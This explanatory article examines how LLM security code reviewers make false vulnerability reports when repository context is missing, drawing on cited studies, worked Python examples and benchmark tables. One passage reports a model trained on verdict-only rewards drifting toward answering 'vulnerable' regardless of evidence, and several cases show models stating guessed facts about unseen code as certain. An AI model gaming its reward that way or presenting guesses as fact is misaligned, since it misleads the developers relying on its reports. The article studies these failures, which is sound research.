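# Contextual hallucination in LLM-based code review: false vulnerability reports from missing repository context, and what reduces them

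## What a model sees in a security review and what it has to guess

Security code review means reading source code to find mistakes that an attacker could exploit. People have traditionally done this alongside automatic scanners, and OWASP's *Code Review*, a guide from a software security nonprofit, says that manual review should keep a prominent place even as scanners improve. Developers now also use large language models (LLMs), the systems behind chatbots such as ChatGPT and Claude. The model receives code and a request to look for vulnerabilities, then returns a verdict, usually with an explanation.

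In *From Vulnerabilities to Remediation*, Basic and Giaretta (2026) reviewed 102 studies of LLMs and code security and noted that models can both overlook real vulnerabilities and report nonexistent ones. Some of these errors have little to do with how well the model reasons, because the code needed to tell whether a vulnerability is real is often elsewhere in the project and the model never received it.

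### Four sizes of input

How much the model receives depends on the tool around it. Four sizes are common:

- A diff lists the lines that a proposed change adds and removes, plus a few unchanged lines around them. Tools that comment on pull requests (changes waiting for approval) usually start from this. Liu, Lin and Thongtanunam (2025), in *Hallucinations in Code Change to Natural Language Generation*, put the choice of such snippets over complete code down to the difficulty of modelling long inputs.
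- A function is one named block of code that other code can run.
- A file usually holds several related functions, together with some of the types and constants they use.
- A repository is the whole project, including its configuration files.

Most research on machine learning for vulnerability detection looks at single functions. *Top Score on the Wrong Exam* (Risse, Liu and Böhme, 2024) surveyed 81 papers from leading venues between 2020 and 2024. In 88% of them, the task was to decide whether one function contains a security flaw. Only ten papers worked with files, whole programs, commits or repositories. Some newer systems start with a whole repository. *Antaeus* (2026) does this and, as a comparison, also gives the same models one function at a time.

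*Context* means everything outside the reviewed function or diff that affects whether that code is safe, including callers, callees, types, configuration and deployment. Some context is missing even from the full repository, such as the settings on the server where the program runs.

### The vocabulary, from one example

Two functions from an imaginary billing website are enough to introduce most of the terms.

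```python
def load_invoice(db, invoice_id):
    return db.execute("SELECT * FROM invoices WHERE id = " + invoice_id)

def invoice_page(request):
    invoice_id = request.args["id"]
    if not invoice_id.isdigit():
        return error(400)
    return render(load_invoice(db, invoice_id))
```

`load_invoice` pastes an invoice number into a database command. An attacker who could put arbitrary text there could change what the command does, an attack called SQL injection. `invoice_page` takes the number from the web request, rejects anything except digits, and only then calls `load_invoice`.

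Suppose a model has to review `load_invoice`.

- A *caller* is a function that calls the reviewed code: `invoice_page`.
- A *callee* is a function that the reviewed code calls: `db.execute`.
- A *source* is a point where untrusted data enters the program: `request.args["id"]`.
- A *sink* is an operation where such data can do harm: `db.execute` again.
- A *sanitiser* makes data safe, for example by escaping the characters that have a special meaning in HTML.
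- A *guard* is a check that stops unsafe data from getting through: the `isdigit()` line.

GitHub's *CodeQL now supports sanitizers and validators in models-as-data* (2026) makes the same distinction between sanitisers and guards. A sanitiser's output counts as safe, whereas a guard returns a yes or no and protects only the branch taken when the input passes the check.

The Common Weakness Enumeration (CWE) is a public catalogue of weakness types. SQL injection is CWE-89, and null pointer dereference is CWE-476. OpenSSF's *NULL Pointer Dereference* (2025) defines the latter as using a pointer that the program expects to be valid but that is null. This usually causes a crash. A CVE number instead identifies one vulnerability in one product.

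*Static analysis* examines a program without running it, usually by applying rules to its structure and data flow. A rule for the tool Semgrep could name `request.args` as a source and `db.execute` as a sink, and Semgrep would then report any path between them that no sanitiser interrupts. By default, Semgrep follows data only within one function. Its Pro version can also follow data across functions, which is called *interprocedural analysis*, and for some languages across files. GitHub's *About data flow analysis* makes the same distinction for CodeQL and adds that tracking data through the whole program typically takes more time and computation.

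Static analysis has a context problem too. Risse and colleagues point out that tools confined to one function often report false positives. But given only `load_invoice`, the rule above would find no source and report nothing, while a language model given the same two lines can hallucinate a source.

Three numbers describe how well a human or machine reviewer does. A *report* is one claimed vulnerability, and a *false report* claims a vulnerability that does not exist in the repository as it stands. Suppose a tool produces ten reports on a repository with eight real vulnerabilities, and four of the reports are true, each about a different vulnerability. *Precision*, the share of reports that are true, is 4/10, or 40%. The *false discovery rate*, the share that are false, is one minus precision, or 60%. *Recall*, the share of real vulnerabilities that the tool reports, is 4/8, or 50%. In practice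 nobody knows the full number of real vulnerabilities, so researchers compute recall over known ones. In *LLM-based Code Auditing by Inferring and Evaluating Developer Assumptions*, Liu and Böhme (2026) give a recall of 0.78 for their system CREED, which found and correctly explained 39 of 50 known vulnerabilities.

### How much a single function leaves open

A model that sees only a single function has to guess almost everything that determines whether it is vulnerable, according to Risse and colleagues. Two security researchers spent more than 150 hours on 300 functions that three popular datasets labelled vulnerable. About half did not contain the vulnerability. In the 151 that did, the function's own code was never enough to identify the flaw. Depending on the dataset, 43–52% of the flaws depended on other functions and 40–47% on the arguments that callers pass in. The rest depended on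 type declarations, global variables and macros, or the environment in which the program runs.

A typical case is CVE-2021-29599, in which a function in the machine learning library TensorFlow Lite divides by a parameter, `num_splits`, and crashes if the parameter is zero. Whether the parameter can be zero depends on the function's callers.

Li, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Graph Is the Verifier*, found a lower share, with 99 of 138 vulnerable functions (71.7%) needing evidence from outside the function. They used an LLM, Claude Opus 4.8, as the judge and gave it each function with a summary of the confirmed defect. The human labellers had read the patches, so both studies judged with hindsight, and the gap probably comes from different samples and different ideas of what counts as decidable. Li and colleagues found the missing evidence in callees in 60% of the 99 cases, in validation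 by callers in 19%, in types and global constants in 13%, and in earlier steps of the data flow in 8%.

All of these functions were really vulnerable, though. For false reports the more telling experiment is a smaller one by Risse and colleagues. They took 90 functions labelled secure and tried to invent, for each, a reasonable surrounding program in which it would be vulnerable. They succeeded for 82. If a model has only the function, a story in which the function is dangerous is nearly always available, and nothing in the input contradicts it. (The datasets consist mostly of C code, and the proportion may differ in other languages.)

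### What counts as a contextual hallucination

With only `load_invoice` as input, a model might report that the code is open to SQL injection because `invoice_id` comes from the web request without validation. This is a *contextual hallucination*, a claim in a review that meets four conditions:

1. It concerns code or conditions outside the model's input. Here, that is what the callers do.
2. The input does not support it. Nothing in `load_invoice` shows whether anyone validates the number.
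3. It is false. `invoice_page` does validate the number.
4. The verdict depends on it. Take away the missing validation and no vulnerability remains.

A conditional statement can avoid the problem, though someone still has to find out whether the condition ever holds. For example, it is true that `load_invoice` is open to injection if any caller passes unchecked text. Liu and Böhme built CREED around statements of this form. It infers what the developer assumed, works out when the assumption would fail, and labels the result a potential vulnerability.

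The third condition is the hardest to apply because judging it requires the repository, whichever model did the review. Liu, Lin and Thongtanunam had annotators compare model-written review comments with the diffs behind them. Depending on the model, the annotators marked 22% to 43% of comments "unsure" because a decision required facts about the project. A recurring reason was that the comment mentioned functions, default values or environments that the diff did not show, which Liu et al. call knowledge overreach. The models were small (8 billion parameters at most) and the comments were about code in general, so the percentages are weak evidence of how a current model would perform in a security review.

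The term "contextual hallucination" has no settled meaning. *Lookback Lens* (Chuang, Qiu and colleagues, 2024) uses it for nearly the opposite situation, in which the input contains the correct facts but the model gets them wrong anyway, for instance when summarising an article. *LEMON* (2026) still follows that usage. A reader who meets the phrase elsewhere should check whether the relevant fact was in the input.

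### Hard cases

A model that sees only the TensorFlow Lite function and reports that callers can pass zero is correct, but it has no grounds for saying so. The same report about an identical function would be a contextual hallucination in a project where every caller rules out zero. The two cases differ only in code the model never saw. Lucky guesses still do damage in training. When Li and colleagues rewarded a model for correct verdicts alone, it drifted towards answering "vulnerable". It flagged both the vulnerable function and its patched version in 31.7% of pairs, compared with 19.0% when the reward also covered the evidence it cited and the weakness type it named.

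A false statement about code that is in the input fails the first condition. In one example from Liu, Lin and Thongtanunam, a model recommends passing `tlsClientConfig` to a function, although both the old and new lines in the diff already pass it. Chuang and colleagues would classify this misreading as contextual hallucination, but it should be separated from errors caused by missing context because fetching more of the repository doesn't fix it.

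A model can also reach the right verdict for the wrong reason. For example, a function may write past the end of a buffer, but the model flags it for a null pointer that no caller ever passes. A yes-or-no score counts this as a success, even though the null pointer claim is a false report based on a contextual hallucination and the buffer overflow is still undiscovered. If the model had correctly identified the buffer overflow and only got a caller's name wrong, the fourth condition would not be met and the report would still be valid. Liu and Böhme's scoring catches the misdiagnosis because a finding has to match the known vulnerability in both its root cause and the conditions that trigger it. Yes-or-no scoring can be badly misleading. Risse and colleagues trained a simple classifier on word counts alone, and it reached an F1 score (a combination of precision and recall) of 86% on the BigVul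 dataset, ten points below the best published technique. On another dataset, DiverseVul, it reached only 11%, against 48% for the best technique.

The most debatable case is advice to add a check that the program does not need, such as a null check in a function whose callers all check already. The suggestion itself is good practice. GCVE's *CWE-476* entry, in a public vulnerability database, recommends checking any pointer that could be null before use. The suggestion is also consistent with CWE, which MITRE's *New to CWE* describes as a list of weaknesses that "can become vulnerabilities", so a weakness need not be a vulnerability yet. The advice becomes a false report when the reviewer claims that the program will crash. Risse and colleagues take up a related distinction from static analysis research between manifest bugs, which are bugs whatever the caller does, and latent bugs, which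 need a particular kind of caller. Reporting a latent bug as latent is accurate and helps whoever writes the next caller. The distinction is harder to apply to a library, because most callers belong to other people's projects and it may be impossible to establish that they all check.

### Other hallucinations about code

Most of the discussion of hallucination in programming concerns code that models write. Zhang, Wang and colleagues (2025), in *LLM Hallucinations in Practical Code Generation*, sorted the errors of six models and included a category for conflicts with the project, such as calls to methods that do not exist. Invented package names are another well-known example. Missing repository context can cause these errors too, but they tend to be found sooner. Hallucinations in generated code are easier to spot because the code doesn't work properly or at all, according to *Nonsense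 and Malicious Packages* in Communications of the ACM. A false claim about a caller in a review doesn't cause a failure like this, so it goes unnoticed until someone reads the caller.

Review comments that do not match the diff are a more closely related problem. *HalluJudge* (Tantithamthavorn, Lin and colleagues, 2026) gives the example of a comment warning of SQL injection on a change that touches no SQL. The paper counts any claim the diff does not support as context misalignment, even if the rest of the repository makes it true, whereas a contextual hallucination must also be false.

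### What missing context hides

The same missing context also causes models to miss real vulnerabilities. CVE-2022-21723 is an out-of-bounds read in PJSIP, a communications library. Li and colleagues show the faulty function, `pj_scan_get_char`, which reads the character at the current position and moves forward one step. The function looks harmless without the structure that defines where the buffer ends and the caller that, on malformed input, moves the position past that end. If a model calls the function safe on the grounds that the caller keeps the position in bounds, that claim also meets all four conditions for a contextual hallucination, but it leaves a vulnerability in the product instead of producing a false report.

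Fewer reports are therefore not in themselves an improvement. Suppose the tool with ten reports, four of them true, gets a filter that discards five false reports and one true one. Precision rises from 40% to 75%, which will please the developers who read the reports, but recall falls from 50% to 37.5%. Risse and colleagues consider the extreme case, a detector that declines to answer whenever the function alone is not enough to decide whether it is vulnerable. It would avoid guessing, but it could detect only vulnerabilities that need no context, and their sample of 151 contained none.

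## How missing code becomes a false vulnerability report

A report of SQL injection makes several claims at once, and a single function can support only some of them. The following function comes from an imaginary online shop:

```python
def find_orders(db, customer_id, newest_first=True):
    query = "SELECT id, placed_on, total FROM orders"
    query += f" WHERE customer_id = {customer_id}"
    if newest_first:
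        query += " ORDER BY placed_on DESC"
    rows = db.execute(query)
    orders = []
    for row in rows:
        orders.append(format_order(row))
    return orders
```

A model that reports SQL injection here has to assert seven things:

| Claim | Visible in the function? |
|---|---|
| The function pastes `customer_id` into the text of the query | Yes |
| It does not check or convert the value first | Yes |
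| `db.execute` sends that text to an SQL database unchanged | No, `db` could be the project's own wrapper |
| Some part of the program calls `find_orders` | No |
| The value can come from someone untrusted | No |
| Nothing checks or converts the value before the call | No |
| An attacker can reach the running program and would gain something | No |

The right verdict depends on the five claims that the model cannot check. Suppose the same function appears in three repositories:

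- In one, a web page calls `find_orders(db, int(request.args["customer"]))`. Python's `int` turns the text "7" into a number and raises an error for "7 OR 1=1", so an attacker cannot add anything to the query. The report is false.
- In another, the page passes `request.args["customer"]` as it arrived. A visitor who sends "7 OR 1=1" gets every customer's orders. The report is true.
- In the last, nothing calls `find_orders`. The repository as it stands has no vulnerability, although whoever writes the first caller could create one.

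A model that receives only `find_orders` gets the same input in all three cases, so no amount of reasoning can lead it to the right verdict in all of them.

Telling the model to be more cautious doesn't solve this. Suppose a fraction *p* of such look-alike functions are vulnerable and the model flags a fraction *q* of all of them. The model can't tell the vulnerable ones from the safe ones, so on average it flags the same fraction of each. Recall is then *q*, but precision is *p* regardless of *q*. More caution lowers *q*, which reduces false and true reports in the same proportion. Real functions do contain clues, such as a parameter named `raw_input`, so a model can achieve higher precision to the extent that those clues are informative.

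### Two documented cases

Li, Xu and colleagues (2025), in *Everything You Wanted to Know About LLM-based Vulnerability Detection*, a study in which the best model reached 67% accuracy once it had such context, describe a false report about a function named `enl_ipc_get`. The function assembles a message from pieces of 12 characters. Its original version kept the total length in a variable too small for messages over 64 KB, so the program could reserve too little memory and write past the end of it (CVE-2017-7875). The developers fixed this with a larger type. The researchers then gave GPT-4o, an OpenAI model from 2024, the fixed function without the functions it calls. The false report came about as follows:

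1. GPT-4o could see that `enl_ipc_get` calls `erealloc` to enlarge the message buffer and then uses the result without checking it.
2. It could not see `erealloc` itself. The name resembles `realloc`, the standard C function for resizing memory, which returns a null pointer when it fails. GPT-4o assumed that `erealloc` does the same.
3. If so, a failure would overwrite the only pointer to the old buffer, and the program would lose track of that memory. GPT-4o reported a memory leak and gave the verdict "vulnerable".
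4. In the actual project, `erealloc` reacts to a failure by calling `eprintf`, which prints an error and ends the program. Nothing after the failed call runs, so there is no leak.

Li, Xu and colleagues add that the next line of the function would write through the null pointer, but this depends on the same wrong assumption. They call the model's reasoning sensible given the context it had, and think human experts could not have judged the function reliably either. Even the code of `erealloc` might not have been enough, because the deciding fact is two calls away, in `eprintf`, which sounds like a function that only prints.

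The researchers also gave GPT-4o the original, vulnerable function together with its callees. This time the model claimed that `msg_data`, the incoming piece, might be shorter than 12 bytes, but callers always supply at least 12. The model was now guessing about the callers instead of the callees.

The other case comes from *LLM-based Vulnerability Detection at Project Scale* (Li, Jiang and colleagues, 2026), a study that ran scanners and coding agents on whole repositories. One agent, Anthropic's Claude Code with Claude Sonnet 4.6, reported a memory leak in `create_cache`, a function in the Linux kernel's memory management code. The function allocates a cache, stores it in `pool->handle_cachep`, and can then return early with an error without releasing it.

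However, `create_cache` received `pool` as a pointer, so its caller can still access the cache after the failure. That caller, `zs_create_pool`, jumps to its error handling and calls `zs_destroy_pool`. This calls `destroy_cache`, which releases the cache. The researchers attribute the mistake to truncated interprocedural context. They classified 5,896 false positives, including those from conventional scanners, and attributed 861 to this cause.

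Unlike GPT-4o, Claude Code could have looked up the missing code. If it never opened the caller, the report is a contextual hallucination that a longer search would have prevented, but more searching would not have helped if it opened the caller and misunderstood which code was responsible for the cleanup. The session logs give some evidence that it stopped too early. Claude Code used its tools about 21 times per warning, while OpenAI's Codex used its tools about 32 times and had a much smaller share of false reports. The two agents run on different models, though, so the amount of tool use may not explain the difference.

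A similar-looking leak was real. *How Far Have We Gone in Vulnerability Detection Using Large Language Models* (2023) describes another kernel function, `qrtr_tun_write_iter`, which allocates memory, calls `copy_from_iter_full`, and returns without freeing the memory if that call fails (CVE-2019-19079). No caller could free the memory because the pointer is in a local variable, but the paper points out that the callee might have freed it. To distinguish the real leak from the false one, a reviewer has to find which other code has the pointer and then read that code.

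### What models invent

The invented facts in such reports fall into six kinds, which differ in where a reviewer would have to look to correct them:

- Data origin. The model claims that untrusted data reaches the function, for example that `customer_id` comes from a web request. Checking this means following the value back to where it enters the program, possibly through many callers.
- Caller behaviour. The model claims that a caller passes a dangerous value or fails to clean up, as with `create_cache`. In a test by Trad, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *Structured Security Explanations for Learning-Based Vulnerability Detection*, GPT-5.5, DeepSeek V4 Pro and Gemini 2.5 Pro all reported the same harmless function, `r_bin_java_print_float_cp_summary`, because it follows a chain of pointers without checking them.
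- Callee behaviour. The model gives a called function properties that it lacks, as with `erealloc`.
- Sanitisers and guards. The model claims that nothing makes the data safe on its way to the sink. In the shop whose page calls `int`, this is the false claim.
- Build configuration. The model assumes that certain code is part of the finished program. Risse and colleagues describe a buffer overflow in the image library JasPer (CVE-2014-8158) that depends on whether the build defines a macro called `HAVE_VLA`. Without the macro, the compiler includes a buffer of fixed size, which can be too small.
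- Deployment. The model assumes something about where the program runs and who can use it. If only the database administrator can run `find_orders`, from a command line, an injection gives that person no new power. The repository may contain no record of this.

The kinds overlap, since the call to `int` is both a sanitiser and something a caller does. Missing context isn't always the reason a model overlooks a sanitiser. Li, Jiang and colleagues found that models often miss one on a path they have already followed.

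A model can make a mistake about build configuration even when all the code is available. The text editor Vim has two functions named `gui_mch_destroy_scrollbar`, one for Windows and one for the operating system Haiku, and any build contains at most one of them. Li, Jiang and colleagues used Vim to test tools that look for use-after-free bugs, in which a program uses memory it has already released. A model matched the first of two consecutive calls to `gui_mch_destroy_scrollbar` with the Haiku version and the second with the Windows version, then analysed a sequence of steps that no copy of Vim can carry out. The model lacked information about which files the build leaves out, and more source files would not have supplied it.

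### Why models guess

Researchers have proposed several reasons why models fill these gaps. Most of the evidence comes from individual cases or from experiments designed for another purpose.

Models may report false vulnerabilities because they assume a project follows patterns common in their training code. *Antaeus* argues that a model given an isolated function has to fill the gaps from general knowledge or training patterns, which is unreliable when a project defines its own macros and constants. It also argues that a model tends to flag the safety conditions usually associated with an operation, even if the project already meets them. The `erealloc` case fits this explanation well, and so does a false report in which a model mistook a variable named `new` for newly allocated memory, presumably because `new` allocates memory in C++.

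Li, Jiang and colleagues came closest to testing this when they told four tools which functions allocate and release memory in each project. All four then found many more real leaks, and Claude Code's recall reached 96%. Knowing the project's own functions clearly matters, but the experiment measured missed vulnerabilities, not false reports. A direct test of the learned-defaults explanation would be to give `erealloc` an unfamiliar name and see whether the false report disappears.

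The prompt may also encourage guessing, since a request to find vulnerabilities suggests that there are some. Liu and Böhme ran two prompts on the same 50 functions with Claude Sonnet 4.6. One asked for vulnerabilities, if any, followed by a yes-or-no label, and produced 141 findings. The other, CREED's, asked for all potential vulnerabilities and produced 310. The wording clearly affects how much a model reports, but it's less clear that the additional findings are false. When the researchers checked CREED's first finding for each function, 27 did not match the known vulnerability, but 14 of these were other real vulnerabilities.

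Trad and colleagues provide indirect evidence with VulnLens, a system that has a model describe a function from seven angles, such as data flow and memory access. The prompt forbids any verdict and tells the model to record facts about callers or other unseen code as missing. Two reviewers checked 210 of GPT-5.4's descriptions. One rated 205 fully correct, and the other 209. So a capable model can describe an isolated function while inventing almost nothing. The instructions are not enough on their own, though, because a smaller DeepSeek model with the same prompts got only 122 and 138 fully correct.

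A third possible cause is training on isolated functions. Datasets of such functions usually label a function as vulnerable if a security fix changed it. Risse and colleagues found that these labels are often wrong. For example, a fix may add a buffer size to a function's parameters, which also changes every function that calls it, so the callers are labeled vulnerable although nothing was wrong with them. Such side effects accounted for 38–66% of the wrong labels, depending on the dataset. PrimeVul, a newer dataset, leaves out most fixes that touch several functions, but *Beyond Function-Level Analysis* (2026) shows that even a fix confined to one function can be impossible to understand without the code around it.

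A model trained on these labels has to give a definite answer even when the input does not support one, and it may learn to rely on superficial signs of danger. Such signs can be enough for a high score on some of these datasets, as Risse and colleagues showed with a word-count classifier. This does not prove that detection models rely on them, and the explanation is conjecture for general models such as GPT-4o, which learn from far more varied material.

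Finally, models may guess because they treat a missed vulnerability as worse than a false report. Suppose a missed vulnerability does harm *M*, a false report does harm *F*, and the model puts the probability that the function is vulnerable at *P*. Reporting it is worthwhile if *P* × *M* is greater than (1 − *P*) × *F*, or equivalently if *P* is greater than *F* / (*F* + *M*). If a missed vulnerability is nine times as harmful as a false report, the threshold is 10%, and nine out of ten reports at that threshold will be false. A reviewer with these priorities would produce many false reports even if it made no errors in judgment. But no experiment described here shows that models have learned such a trade-off. Such a trade-off also would not explain why a model states as fact that a caller passes unchecked data, rather than saying that a caller might.

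### Letting the model answer "not sure"

The remaining explanation is that models guess because they have to answer yes or no. Zibaeirad and Vieira (2025), in *Reasoning with LLMs for Zero-Shot Vulnerability Detection*, tested ten open models on 593 vulnerabilities from the Linux kernel, Mozilla and Xen. Their simplest prompt asked whether a given weakness was present and allowed only yes or no. Qwen2.5-Coder 7B recognised 0.34% of the vulnerable samples and DeepSeek-V2 recognised 93.93%. But DeepSeek-V2 was right about only 2.87% of the patched versions, so its high score came from answering yes to almost everything. When forced to choose, some of these models apparently defaulted to one answer, largely regardless of the code.

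For their other prompts, the researchers added a third label, "not sure", for replies that expressed uncertainty, asked for more context or ignored the required format. This label applied to 20.3% of replies to a prompt for step-by-step reasoning, and to 9.1% of replies to one that also asked the model to verify its answer and rate its confidence. Because these figures include replies that only ignored the format, they overstate how often models recognised that something was missing.

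Zibaeirad and Vieira count this decrease in "not sure" answers as an improvement, and accuracy did rise. But if the right, wrong and "not sure" answers add up to 100%, wrong answers about patched code also rose, from about 25% to 33% between the two prompts. (For one model the shares add up to slightly more than 100%, so these numbers are approximate.) On vulnerable code, wrong answers stayed at about 34%, and most of the replies that changed from "not sure" became "vulnerable". The verification step may therefore have made models more likely to give a definite answer without making them much better at telling vulnerable code from patched code. Li, Xu and colleagues object that a "not sure" option does not address the missing context.

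Models given the option to abstain may not use it even when they should. *When Confidence Fails* (2026) removed the correct answer from multiple-choice medical questions and offered "insufficient information" as an alternative. GPT-4o chose it in 38% of cases, the highest rate of any model tested. *AbstentionBench* (2025) found that reasoning models, which work through a problem at length before answering, also fail on unanswerable questions. Neither study is about code, and newer models may do better, but the results suggest that letting models abstain is not enough to stop them from guessing.

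Abstaining also has a cost in missed vulnerabilities. Trad and colleagues gave several models 526 C and C++ functions, one at a time, of which 266 were vulnerable. The models had to answer yes or no, so a model that found the evidence insufficient could only withhold a report by answering "not vulnerable". According to the researchers, GPT-5.4 and GPT-5.5 often did this when the answer depended on missing callees, on what callers guarantee, or on the behaviour of a framework. Gemini 2.5 Pro was more willing to act on whatever looked suspicious in the function. The numbers of functions below follow from the published percentages:

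| Model | Vulnerabilities missed (of 266) | False reports (of 260 safe functions) | Precision |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 13 | 156 | 61.9% |
| DeepSeek V4 Pro | 77 | 74 | 71.9% |
| GPT-5.5 | 123 | 45 | 76.1% |
| GPT-5.4 | 145 | 22 | 84.6% |

GPT-5.4 made 134 fewer false reports than Gemini and missed 132 more vulnerabilities. Some of Gemini's guesses were valuable, since it alone detected 12 of the vulnerable functions. One of these reads a dimension of its input without checking that the dimension exists, a flaw the developers later fixed. Precision rises down the table, so the functions must contain some clues about which are vulnerable, or at least about how the dataset labels them.

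Gemini's tendency to guess brought no such benefit on another dataset, SecVulEval. It flagged 173 of 250 vulnerable functions and 174 of 250 safe ones. Its precision was 49.9%, almost exactly the share of vulnerable functions in the test, which is what the calculation for `find_orders` predicts for a model with no evidence either way.

Trad and colleagues also gave two models their own seven descriptions of each function, including notes on missing context, and asked for a verdict. The smaller DeepSeek model became more cautious in general, with false reports falling from 36.2% to 20.8% of safe functions and recall falling from 55.3% to 38.0%. GPT-5.4's recall fell from 45.5% to 39.8% with no reduction in false reports, which stayed at 8.5% of safe functions. The descriptions contain much more than the notes on missing context, so the notes may not be responsible for the whole change, but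 there is little sign that reminding a model of what it can't see improves its judgement.

A reader also can't tell from a plain "not vulnerable" whether the model found the function safe or lacked the evidence to decide. "Not sure" separates these two cases, but the reader still doesn't know what to look up.

CREED's conditional findings avoid this problem by stating when a function would be unsafe. Of the 50 first findings that Liu and Böhme inspected, 13 were false positives. In ten of these, CREED correctly identified the dangerous condition, but a caller or a called guard already prevented it. In the other three, CREED missed a restriction inside the function.

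Conditional findings take time to check because CREED produces 7.9 of them for each known vulnerability it identifies. When Liu and Böhme had further agents debate and filter the findings, that ratio fell to 2.8, but recall fell from 0.78 to 0.36. A conditional finding is more useful than "not sure" because it names the missing fact. So in the ten cases where a caller or guard already handled the danger, a reviewer could have dismissed the finding by reading that code.

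## How to count false reports and trace their causes

A model that rarely flags safe code can still produce mostly false reports, because nearly all the code in a repository is safe. If the model reviews functions one at a time, its precision depends on the share *p* of functions that are vulnerable, the recall *r*, and the false-alarm rate *f*, which is the share of safe functions that it flags.

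precision = *pr* / (*pr* + (1 − *p*)*f*)

Suppose a repository has 10,000 functions, 20 of them vulnerable, and a model has a recall of 0.8 and a false-alarm rate of 5%. It flags 16 of the 20 vulnerable functions and 499 of the 9,980 safe ones, so its precision is 16/515, or 3.1%. If the false-alarm rate drops to 0.5%, the model still makes about 50 false reports, and precision rises to about 24%. For half of its reports to be true, it could flag only about one safe function in 620. Finding all 20 vulnerabilities at a false-alarm rate of 5% would raise precision only from 3.1% to 3.9%.

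The same model would look far better on most research datasets, which contain a much larger share of vulnerable functions. Risse and colleagues give that share for three of them, and the formula does the rest:

| Code under review | Share of functions labelled vulnerable | Precision if *r* = 0.8 and *f* = 5% |
|---|---|---|
| Devign dataset | 47.9% | 93.6% |
| DiverseVul dataset | 5.4% | 47.7% |
| BigVul dataset | 4.5% | 43.0% |
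| The imaginary repository | 0.2% | 3.1% |

Published precision from a balanced test is a poor guide to precision on a whole project. In the test by Trad and colleagues, where about half the functions were vulnerable, GPT-5.4 had a precision of 84.6%. With the same recall and false-alarm rate, it would find nine of the 20 vulnerabilities in the imaginary repository and make roughly 850 false reports, a precision of about 1%. That estimate is probably too low, because a real repository has many trivial functions that no model would flag.

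The term "false positive rate" is also ambiguous, because it can mean the share of safe functions that are reported as vulnerable or the share of reports that are false. In the first example above, 5% of safe functions produce a false report, but 97% of reports are false. Basic and Giaretta list published false positive rates of 34–65% for language models in one comparison and 63–97% in another. They warn that direct comparisons are inconclusive because the studies use such different metrics and datasets.

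### Eleven tools on 24 projects

One way around artificial proportions is to run tools on whole projects and check what they report. Li, Jiang and colleagues did this with 11 tools:

- Two general coding agents, Codex with GPT-5.4 and Claude Code with Claude Sonnet 4.6.
- Five specialised systems that use a language model within a fixed procedure. RepoAudit and LLMDFA have models trace data from sources to sinks. KNighter has a model turn past security fixes into rules for a static analyser. IRIS has a model pick out sources and sinks for CodeQL, and INFERROI has one identify the statements that acquire or release a resource.
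- Four scanners that use no language model: CodeQL, Semgrep, SpotBugs and the Clang Static Analyzer.

The researchers chose 24 actively maintained projects or parts of projects, 15 in Java and nine in C or C++, including several parts of the Linux kernel. Each had a history of one of eight weakness types, such as memory leaks, null pointer dereferences or path traversal. They took up to 300 reports per tool and project, 6,442 in all. Codex then inspected each report alongside the repository and labelled 5,896 (91.5%) false.

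The table shows the false discovery rates. Those for the specialised systems come from runs with GPT-5.4, although the researchers also ran each system with the model its developers had used. A dash means the tool did not cover that language in this study.

| Tool | C/C++ reports per project | C/C++ false discovery rate | Java reports per project | Java false discovery rate |
|---|---|---|---|---|
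| Codex | 2.4 | 9.09% | 1.5 | 31.82% |
| Claude Code | 6.0 | 74.07% | 5.1 | 81.82% |
| RepoAudit | 50.3 | 95.41% | – | – |
| KNighter | 30.0 | 95.56% | – | – |
| IRIS | – | – | 22.3 | 78.73% |
| LLMDFA | – | – | 1.7 | 100.00% |
| INFERROI | – | – | 356.0 | 96.02% |
| CodeQL | 752.7 | 86.01% | 6.7 | 77.00% |
| Semgrep | 4.4 | 100.00% | 27.4 | 92.71% |
| Clang Static Analyzer | 38.3 | 85.51% | – | – |
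| SpotBugs | – | – | 67.2 | 86.21% |

The tools that made the most false reports dominate the overall figure of 91.5%, so it does not describe any particular tool. IRIS with its original model, GPT-4, made 1,870 of the 5,896 false reports, while Codex made nine. On these projects, Claude Code made more reports than Codex (131 versus 44), but fewer of them were true (28 versus 35).

A newer model did not reliably lower the specialised systems' false discovery rates. When GPT-5.4 replaced GPT-4 in IRIS, the rate fell from 97.80% to 78.73%. But when it replaced the smaller o3-mini in KNighter, the rate rose from 81.25% to 95.56%, and the number of reports rose from 48 to 270.

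CodeQL's high number for C and C++ comes mostly from gpac, a multimedia project where it reported 6,345 possible null pointers. CodeQL flagged every call where the code didn't check the returned pointer. In 4,827 of these reports, about three quarters, the called functions never return null under the project's conventions, so the callers had no need to check, and accounting for that one fact would have removed these reports.

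Li, Jiang and colleagues used a separate set of 265 known vulnerabilities to measure how many the tools miss. Of the 110 in C and C++, Codex found 66 and Claude Code found 65; of the 155 in Java, Codex found 99 and Claude Code found 127. Claude Code's extra reports on Java therefore came with much better recall.

The separate test also shows how much the definition of a false report matters. The researchers counted a report as false if it was in a file with a known vulnerability but did not match that vulnerability, even though it might have been a different real flaw. By this rule, Codex's precision on C and C++ was 40%, compared with 91% on the open projects, where Codex's labels were based on whether each report was correct in itself. The projects also differ, so the rule may not explain the whole gap, but some of CREED's unmatched reports were true.

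### What caused the false reports

To find out why the reports were wrong, two of the researchers went through 355 reports by hand, which took more than 150 hours, and listed eight causes. Codex then assigned one cause to each of the 5,896 false reports.

The most common cause, with 3,734 reports (63.33%), was what Li, Jiang and colleagues call incorrect program-point classification. The tool mistakes a harmless statement or call for one that matters to a vulnerability, such as a sink. For example, IRIS treated Java's `Map.put()`, which merely stores a value in a lookup table, as a dangerous operation. Another 861 reports (14.60%) came from truncated interprocedural context, where the tool did not follow the data far enough across functions or files, as in the false memory leak in `create_cache`. A further 543 reports (9.21%) overlooked a guard, a sanitiser, or a step that initialises or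 releases something. The remaining 758 had less common causes, including impossible control flow (401) and paths that the program's conditions rule out (247).

These shares depend heavily on which tools the study included. IRIS with GPT-4 alone accounts for 1,640 of the misclassified program points. Without that one configuration, their share falls to 52% and the share for truncated context rises to 19%. The tools also differ greatly from one another:

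| Tool | False reports | Truncated context | Misclassified program point | Missed guard, sanitiser or similar |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CodeQL | 704 | 35.8% | 16.2% | 9.4% |
| Clang Static Analyzer | 295 | 29.5% | 29.2% | 3.7% |
| Semgrep | 345 | 27.0% | 49.3% | 16.5% |
| INFERROI (GPT-5.4) | 338 | 21.9% | 53.6% | 22.5% |
| Claude Code | 103 | 19.4% | 41.7% | 18.4% |
| SpotBugs | 544 | 18.2% | 65.4% | 8.6% |
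| RepoAudit (GPT-5.4) | 395 | 9.1% | 74.9% | 3.5% |
| IRIS (GPT-5.4) | 211 | 5.2% | 55.0% | 21.3% |
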